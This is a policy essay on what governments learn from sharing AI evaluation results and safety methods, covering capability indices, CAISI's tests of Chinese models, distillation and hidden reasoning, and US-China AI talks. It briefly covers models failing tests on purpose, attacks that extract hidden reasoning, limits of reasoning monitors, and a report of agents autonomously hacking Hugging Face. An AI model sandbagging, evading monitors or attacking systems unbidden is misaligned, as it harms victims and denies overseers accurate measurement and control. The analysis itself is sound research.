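Tests of dangerous knowledge reveal the most about a model's general capability, and they are among the tests whose results governments have most reason to exchange. Jailbreak tests, which measure how easily a user can trick a model into breaking its rules, reveal much less, because a model's resistance to jailbreaks probably depends more on how hard the developer has worked on it than on its general capability.

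The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test. Root mean square calibration error, which leaves out that reward, had a correlation of only 0.20. Two governments comparing how well their models recognise uncertainty could therefore reveal a lot or very little about how accurate those models are, depending on which measure they shared.

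These correlations come from models much weaker than those of 2026 and may have changed. A developer that removes dangerous knowledge from a strong model would break the correlation between the weapons tests and general capability. Ren and colleagues found that intuition was a poor guide to which tests track capability, and recommended that anyone who creates a safety test measure and report its correlation. A government would need that correlation for current models before it could judge how much a score reveals about general capability.

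### Turning points into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to estimate a developer's lead from evaluation scores. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic's 5-point lead equals about four months of progress.

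This figure is less certain than it looks. If each score had a standard error of 2 points, the 95% range for the gap would run from zero to about 10 points, or nine months. Epoch AI may also recalibrate the index when it adds models and tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 rather than 169, a difference equivalent to two and a half months. A rival should therefore compare only scores from the same version of the index.

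The conversion also assumes a steady pace of progress. If that pace had recently doubled, the 5-point gap would correspond to only about two months. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect such a change. Detection usually took two to three months, but the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

The leading models recently took four months to improve by 5 points, but that is not a measure of how long a competitor needs to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of Fable 5.2, and the two roughly tied on the index. OpenAI had presumably been developing its model for months, but an outsider could not have known that from the scores of released models.

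A tie on the index also doesn't mean that two models are equally useful. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra is ahead of an earlier Fable model overall but behind it in software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 percentage points lower than Fable 5.2, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A state that wanted to know whether a rival's models could speed up its weapons research would learn more from a test like Hong's than from the index.

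### American evaluations of Chinese models

Governments already use tests to measure how capable a rival's AI is. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published the model's weights, so CAISI could run it on computers it controlled without asking permission. CAISI (2026) judged V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the leading American models.

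CAISI used nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, which made it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. CAISI gave all the models the same kind of software tools and comparable computing budgets. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's own published tests and got the same result, which suggested it was running the model properly.

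To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It resembles the approach of Ho and colleagues but uses results on individual tasks rather than average scores. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

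CAISI then plotted the best American and Chinese models over time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

The gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 varied greatly from test to test. DeepSeek V4 scored 96% against GPT-5.5's 99% on one mathematics contest, 44% against 78% on CAISI's private programming test, and 32% against 71% on CAISI's hacking test. This variation helps explain why estimates of the American lead differ so much. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A 3% gap may mean that two models are nearly equal, or that the tests are too easy to separate them.

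In November 2025, the US government's CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers its successor, Kimi K3, which the British and American governments tested together within days of its release. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits, while leading American models produced them in 20 of 41 tasks. A score of zero does not show how close Kimi K3 came to completing one.

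Britain's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, with leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found the gap in cyber abilities had shrunk during 2026.

Some American analysts want these assessments to come faster. In a report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that China was 3 to 12 months behind and urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Chinese site Huxiu published a translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), so Chinese readers could learn how large the analysts thought the gap was and how they proposed to monitor it.

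### What an official exchange would add

An official exchange would reveal little new about released models, which anyone can test. It would reveal more if it covered unreleased models, classified tests, results that only the developer can obtain, or unpublished failures.

Evaluation results for unreleased models reveal the most about a developer's lead. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts of its models' progress that included three internal models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported the next day that the November model was significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. A comparison of released models would not have shown that advance.

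A rival can estimate an unreleased model's capabilities more precisely if the report also gives scores for a public model. In the AI Security Institute's tests on the simulated network takeover, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A foreign government could run Opus 4.6 on its own tests and use the comparison to estimate how much stronger Mythos Preview was.

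Classified tests could reveal abilities that public ones don't cover, such as finding flaws in a particular weapons system. Results from a developer's best prompts and tools would show the upper limit of the model's abilities, and the methods themselves might give a rival useful know-how. Failures would reveal less about a model's general ability, but a description of a successful jailbreak could help a rival misuse the model.

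Some of the most useful evidence about a developer is private. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI risk evaluator METR, examines a February 2026 report in which Anthropic assessed the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. A rival trying to estimate Anthropic's future lead would learn more from that evidence than from another score for a public model.

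Companies have begun to publish some of this information themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Each such disclosure reduces what an official exchange would add, but it also gives rival states information without requiring anything in return.

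### How well outsiders guess

Anthropic meant its December charts to help companies slow down together. Kaplan (2026) wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published his company's figures for pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and follow instructions, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to push loss below certain limits until they could better understand and monitor their models.

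A rival that had only the loss figures could easily have misjudged the models, because those figures did not reflect the improvement from later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives several examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. At 14 points a year, the 10-point gap between the first and last equals more than eight months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

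The two companies' loss curves also don't show which company is ahead. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. A rival can tell from the shapes how steadily each company has improved.

Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had also typically been too high, according to the company's December statement. The company said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes it as adding that many used "considerably less". A commenter on that post points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the company said only "most".

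Such an error can hide an important part of a lead. If a rival believed that a model had used three times as much computing as it really had, the rival would underestimate the developer's methods by a factor of three. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a factor of three is worth about seven months of progress. The estimate is very uncertain, because the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a fiftyfold one. Even so, the rival would be wrong about what to imitate, and might spend money on chips when it needed better research.

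When Anthropic corrected the error, it gave its rivals intelligence about its capabilities and gave governments information they needed for safety. backslashN worries that international agreements that monitor only the largest computing clusters will not work if leading models need so little computing.

Outsiders can also misjudge the pace of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outsider's post on the forum LessWrong, used Anthropic's disclosures to estimate how far Mythos Preview had jumped ahead. A commenter replied that the company's next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, had fallen back to the earlier trend. According to Anthropic, it was only about 1 point above that trend, which is worth less than a month of progress. The jump may have been real for Mythos, but it did not show that all of Anthropic's models were improving faster.

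These errors concern computing, unreleased models and the speed of progress, which are harder to see from outside than what released models can do. None of the errors proves that outsiders misjudge released models, which they can test directly. An official exchange would reveal the most if it covered the subjects that are harder to see.

### Selective reporting and weak results

A sender can also mislead a rival by choosing which results to share. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro appeared about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 had three times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task. The choice of tests changed the apparent lag by six months, more than the gap between the two leading American models in the earlier example.

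CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did worst. But it chose the subjects and gave all five equal weight, and different subjects or weights would have produced a different estimate of the lag. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that reflected its customers' needs, so the difference does not prove that it tried to deceive.

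The American government has reasons to report a large gap. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". He presented the result as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. A Chinese official would therefore have good reason to check CAISI's measurements, though the government's motives do not make them wrong.

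Some models score lower on tests than they could. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safety filters for Claude Fable 5 refused certain requests or diverted them to a weaker model. One independent tester found that this affected roughly 8% of tasks. If a model could solve 80% of the tasks in a test, but a filter blocked 8% of all the tasks at random and the tester counted these as failures, the score would fall to about 74%. Filters designed to stop cyberattacks or weapons research would probably affect tests of dangerous capabilities much more.

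A score measured with a product's safety filters on accurately describes what an ordinary user can get from it, but understates what the developer can do with the filters off. A state that wanted to appear weaker could exploit this difference. It could also give the model too little computing power during tests, leave out useful tools or train the model to fail certain tasks. A model might also fail on purpose without its developer's knowledge, if its training had taught it to avoid results that would lead to restrictions. A rival should therefore treat a reported score as the least the model can do, unless it has reason to think the score is exaggerated.

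Because scores tend to move together, the rival can partly check this. If a model is excellent at programming but its developer reports that it fails simple hacking tasks, the rival has reason to doubt the report. Ho and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find models that scored higher or lower than their general capability predicted. But a mismatch can also be innocent, because companies specialise and safety filters block some tasks more than others. The rival would have to test the model, or watch someone else test it, to find out which explanation is right.

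## Whether safety methods carry capability know-how

Some AI safety methods would also help a rival build better models. In its January 2025 commentary on China, RAND describes three ways this can happen. A safety method may improve a model directly, a developer may turn a safety test into training material, or safety research may produce an insight that leads to a more efficient design. A fourth way is through elicitation methods, such as better prompts.

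### Training on human feedback

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of a model's answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the usual formula gives the first a 1/[1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)] chance of being chosen, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly.

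*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Human raters preferred the new model's answers to the original's about 85% of the time. The new model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a test of common misconceptions, and produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Raters also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same technique therefore made the models safer and, judged by raters' preferences, improved them more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

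RLHF probably taught the models few new facts. Their scores fell on several standard reading and translation tests, and the researchers had to mix in ordinary training text to limit the loss. The technique mostly made existing abilities easier to use, which still matters to a government that wants to deploy AI. It also isn't specific to safety. RAND points out that a developer could use it to teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as values that Americans would support.

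Researchers published the basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) years ago, so no government could leak it today. Developers still keep some details private, such as their instructions to raters and the way they combine RLHF with other training. A rival might learn something from those details, but their value is hard to estimate from outside.

### Tests, prompts and interpretability

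A test of a dangerous ability can become training material if a computer can grade it. For example, a model can attempt a hacking exercise many times, a program can check which attempts succeeded, and the developer can train a model on the successes. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo et al., 2025) describes a similar process. Models trained on 486 successful solutions to hacking exercises improved their scores on three other sets of exercises by up to 11.6 percentage points.

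Those exercises were already public. The experiment shows that such material is useful for training, but is only indirect evidence about what a rival would do with a government's tests. The danger also depends on how much the government shares. A model trained on 20 tasks might memorise the answers, whereas thousands of tasks with an automatic marking program could teach it a general skill.

The measured effects of elicitation are larger, although the clearest figures are old. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) found that telling an OpenAI model to "think step by step" raised its score from about 10% to 41% on a set of school mathematics problems, and from about 18% to 79% on a set of simpler arithmetic problems. This required no retraining, so a rival that had learned of the instruction before it became public could have used it immediately and for free.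 The same instruction should add much less to a 2026 model that already reasons at length before it answers.

The evidence on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is anecdotal. According to RAND, discoveries in this field have inspired more efficient model designs "in a few cases". Such designs would be especially useful to developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls.

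Poli and colleagues (2023) describe one such design in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They used small tasks inspired by interpretability research to choose between designs, and the result matched the quality of a standard model with 20% less training compute. That saving equals about six weeks of progress at the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate. But they also drew on other ideas, so only part of the saving can be credited to interpretability. A few successes also don't show how often interpretability findings lead to new designs, because nobody counts the ones that don't.

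### Reasoning that overseers and rivals both want

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can read this text for signs that a model has misunderstood its instructions or is planning something harmful. Rivals want the same text for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, because it shows the weaker model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.

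According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic compared training a model on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with training it on summaries of that reasoning. The model scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, when trained on the full reasoning, and 71.8% when trained on the summaries. The difference of 43 problems is too large to attribute to chance, but the model trained on summaries still solved almost nine-tenths as many problems. The total gain from distillation can't be determined without the model's score before training.

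OpenAI ran a similar comparison on programming and defensive security work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that models trained on exact reasoning again outperformed those trained on summaries, but does not give the size of the gap.

OpenAI and Anthropic now hide the exact reasoning of their leading models from customers. According to *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI hides this "protected reasoning" because it can contain information that the model deliberately left out of its answer and can help others reproduce the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) adds that companies have released distilled models without equally strong safeguards, so people could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both companies also have a commercial motive,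 since a distilled model competes with their own products.

Anthropic stops new business customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which attackers had done to make Claude repeat its hidden reasoning. It also runs a filter that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. The company estimates that these measures cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. It says this meant giving up meaningful revenue, since distillers pay for what they use. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

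Such large reductions may still leave a rival with plenty of useful data. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a later campaign of that size lost 99% of its data, 160,000 exchanges would remain. A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University improved a Chinese model with only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, though copying a leading model's full range of skills would take far more.

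A rival can also make up for lower-quality data by training its model further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that after such training, reasoning that attackers reconstructed from ordinary access could be as useful as the full hidden text. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's result, but OpenAI used only light additional training, which may explain why the exact reasoning was still more useful there.

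Hiding the reasoning makes oversight harder. O'Shei objects that customers need to see it because it is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, and may let them stop the agent before it does damage. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. The developer can still read everything, so hiding the reasoning mainly affects customers and outside investigators. Like them, a foreign government would have to trust the developer's account of the model's reasoning.

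Oversight, however, requires far less text than copying. An inspector might need the reasoning from 50 test runs to check a report, while a distiller would usually want thousands of examples or more. Sharing a small sample would do little for a rival's training, but the sample could still be sensitive if it came from an unreleased model or showed how to carry out an attack.

### How much distillation explains China's progress

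If copying from American products explains most of China's recent progress, a cautious exchange between governments would add little to the large amount of know-how China already gets. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took this view of Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

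The advisory gives many details about who copied what, such as that Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, before several of those models existed. GPT-5 did not appear until August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. DeepSeek may have used the later models for subsequent versions of V3, but it could not have used them to train the original R1, which first made the company famous.

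The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this the sharpest point in the advisory, since the figure had convinced markets that a leading model could be built cheaply. Just Security similarly argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Even if both points are right, engineering could still account for most of those gains.

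Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026, carried by AsiaOne) and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

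The documents show that distillation is common but not how much it contributed. Chinese government papers encourage distillation without telling companies to copy American models. Both sides of the dispute also have reasons to favour their own explanation. An American official who blames copying can defend export controls as sound policy that Chinese companies evaded, while people close to those companies would naturally stress the companies' own work.

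Kimi K3 shows that copying does not transfer every ability equally. It produced no complete exploits in the British and American tests, even though Moonshot had allegedly trained it on a leading American model. This may be because Fable 5's safety filters block many hacking requests, which left less to copy. Yet Anthropic says that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, distilled cyber capabilities from American models.

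The new defences could provide better evidence. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, its next models should fall further behind once their developers collect much less American data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the gap stays the same, either Chinese engineering matters more than Washington thinks or the defences are weaker than the companies believe.

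### Which areas of safety research are easier to share

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic assessment of which kinds of safety work rivals could do together. They consider the risks that cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. The table summarizes their reasoning for four areas of research.

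| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of other secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely in most cases | Low if it checks only known facts | Possible, such as chip designs | Hidden backdoors |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Standards that favour one side |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible | Possible but easier to detect | Depends on existing systems | Misuse or tampering |
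| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | High for elicitation methods | Depends on the subject | Greater in joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification usually confirms a claim one side has already made. For example, a method for checking how much computing a training run used would not help anyone train a better model. The two sides can also limit what the method reveals, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did when they agreed to limit camera resolution.

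Verification research still carries risks. Engineers who design a monitoring device for AI chips may need to know how the chips work, and inspectors in a data centre might notice its security systems. A partner could also build a hidden flaw into a shared device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

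Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents or standards for protecting model weights. They mostly record what both sides already know, so they need not reveal anything new. The main danger is political, because states often push for international standards that suit their own companies.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for many purposes. Researchers could use a joint computing centre to study safety or to build a dangerous model. A partner could also tamper with the equipment. But sharing one system would give each partner a better chance of noticing what the others were doing.

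Evaluations are difficult to share with rivals because they involve elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities, and because some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model could attack a country's power stations, testers might need to know how those stations work. A joint test could also give foreign staff access to the model. Research on the basic science of evaluation, or on how well monitoring systems catch misbehaving AI, avoids most of these problems.

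These ratings are researchers' judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues did not examine past exchanges to see what the participants learned, and they deliberately left the specific benefits of each area for later work. A protocol may be safe to share partly because the recipient learns little from it. Verification also looks safer to research than to carry out. Two governments can design an inspection tool together without exposing a secret site, but they face the problem Coe and Vaynman describe when inspectors want to take the tool inside one.

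The four areas are also broad. A test for social bias probably differs more from a test for hacking than evaluations as a whole differ from infrastructure. A government deciding what to share would have to judge each test or tool individually.

### Whether withholding only delays a rival

RAND's simpler approach is to favor nontechnical subjects. It suggests discussing risk management, incident reporting, the "red lines" at which a model's abilities should cause more concern, and the practical experience of running a safety institute. The United States might learn as much from these discussions as China would. When RAND made its case, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to design such a scheme.

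RAND also worries that safer AI could increase the danger, much as a reliable lock might encourage a state to keep more nuclear weapons ready to fire. A Chinese military with better control of its AI might use it in more important roles, even if the systems were still unreliable.

RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's highly skilled AI researchers will discover most of the same methods sooner or later. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster.

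The value of the delay depends on the method. Suppose a rival would need four months to discover a technique that saves 20% of training compute. Sharing the technique now would give the rival that saving four months early. An elicitation method that quadrupled a model's score would be worth much more over the same period, particularly if it revealed a military ability that the rival did not know its model had. Withholding would matter more if progress were twice as fast, because a four-month delay would then cover twice as much progress.

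If a rival will find a method anyway, the benefit of sharing it is also smaller. If Chinese researchers would discover a safety technique in four months, telling them now makes Chinese AI safer for only those four months. The benefit is largest for techniques that a rival would be slow to find or adopt without help. Companies have strong commercial reasons to look for methods that make models more useful, so they will probably find those first. They have less reason to look for methods that only make models safer. Those methods are therefore the most worth sharing, and they are also the least risky to share.

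### What an official exchange adds

China's AI developers already have many ways to learn about American methods. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author.

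People also carry tacit knowledge between companies and countries. Microsoft opened a research centre in China in 1998, and its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the centre introduced deep residual networks, a major advance in the design of AI models, so the centre produced know-how as well as passing it on. This single example does not show how much a typical staff move contributes.

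Product access gives outsiders far more material than a few official meetings could. The access is also mutual. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese models with public weights. American officials who worry about what an exchange would reveal should compare that with what these channels already provide.

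The comparison favours exchange for published methods and released models. It favours exchange less for unpublished elicitation methods, large sets of private test tasks, and the full reasoning of unreleased models, because a rival would struggle to get these from papers or products.

Experts could also help a rival by telling it which published methods work in practice. Suppose researchers have proposed 30 training methods, each costs $2 million to test on a large model, and only three are worth using. A rival company that tested them in random order would need about 23 tests on average to find all three, at a cost of about $46 million. If an American expert mentioned which three the leading developers had adopted, the company could test only those for $6 million. The expert would have saved it about $40 million and much time without revealing any unpublished method.

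## What governments exchange about AI safety in practice

Allied governments have tested AI models together since 2024, sometimes before release. The United States and China have mostly discussed how they might communicate about AI safety.

### Joint tests among allies

The closest exchange so far is between the United States and Britain. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to develop AI tests together. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to new models before release. In November the American institute and its British counterpart published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later they published results for o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

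OpenAI gave staff at both institutes early access to o1. The institutes ran separate tests of hacking, biology, and software and AI development, compared o1 with older models, and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's public release. On 40 public hacking exercises, o1 solved 45%, while the best older model solved 35%. The published report gave scores like these and described the methods in general terms. It left out the exercises that the British institute had written itself, which would lose their value if developers could train on them.

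OpenAI had already released o1 when the report came out, so a rival state learned little from the report that it could not have learned by testing the model itself. The two allies had only learned it sooner. Neither had revealed a secret of its own, because the model belonged to a company that had agreed to both sets of tests.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has kept to less sensitive material. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024, without China. In its first joint exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, on general knowledge, command of several languages and accuracy in answering questions about a supplied text. They found that small differences in set-up changed the scores. A second exercise tested two more open models in ten languages, and a third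 tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The members published a good deal about their methods because the main purpose was to agree on how to test.

Two close allies shared results on unreleased models, while a larger group worked mainly on public ones. Fear of leaks could explain the difference, but open models are also easier to use because testing them doesn't require a company's permission, and several of the group's members had only just set up their institutes.

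Allies are not guaranteed access either. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline in June 2026 to comply with a directive from President Donald Trump barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5. The directive covered use of the models, not evaluation, so it may not have affected the British institute. But the restriction was based on nationality, so Washington was not worried only about China.

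### From Geneva to a notification channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, which the United States had already said it would not negotiate. The two governments issued no joint statement. In November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to reveal anything about its AI.

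Accounts differ on how the talks resumed. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed to a new round after Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the idea came up in May but nobody formalised it. Both may be right if the leaders agreed in principle and left the details to officials.

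On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He did not explain how it would work. ABC News noted in *Bessent* (2026) that Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI". According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, China's commerce ministry confirmed four days later that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. This evidently excludes their earlier talks in Geneva.

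It is less clear whether Trump and Xi approved the channel when they met in Washington that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. A Reuters story in The Straits Times later said that the two leaders had agreed on the alert system there. An oral understanding would fit both accounts.

Bessent described the plans again in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text that the Treasury released, reports that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Reuters instead reported that the two sides had already agreed to establish the channel. Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward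 steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) mentions the dialogue but neither the channel nor the exchange of testing practices. The omission may mean nothing, since this was a short article about the gala dinner where Bessent spoke.

| Item | Proposed | Agreed | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Discussed in May 2026 | By 20 September | First meeting in September |
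| Incident channel | By the United States in September | Reported, but not in a formal agreement | No reported use |
| Exchange of testing practices | Described as expected in November | No published agreement | No reported exchange |
| Exchange of test results | Not among the announced plans | No | No |

Testing practices include who tests a model, how long before release they start, and what happens if it fails. Two governments can discuss all of this without disclosing any test scores. The United States had not settled its own practices. O'Brien reports that an executive order Trump signed in June created a framework for checking the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but companies took part voluntarily and officials were still working out the details.

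An incident alert could reveal more. In July 2026, according to Lim and Kok, about 700 OpenAI agents acting on their own hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If agents like these attacked a Chinese company, Washington could tell Beijing which systems were at risk and that nobody had ordered the attack, without explaining how OpenAI had built the model. The alert would still confirm that an American model could carry out such an attack, though the victim would already know much of this from the attack.

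Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok interviewed, argues that the channel does not require the two countries to trust each other first. It would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents, so that each side could quickly find out what had happened and whether the other had intended it.

### Talks as a source of intelligence

Some Americans value these talks partly for what they reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in July 2026 that dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She added, as Chow reports, that without talks the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

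This is unusually direct evidence that a former official sees safety talks as a source of intelligence. It is also the view of one person who left that post long ago and was trying to show that dialogue served American security. Chu's argument supports holding talks, but if each side attends to learn and tries to say as little as possible, the talks are likely to stay general.

Bessent has come closest to saying something similar while in office. In September he told reporters it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". He may have wanted information about Chinese AI, but he may equally have wanted to prevent misunderstandings, the dialogue's stated purpose.

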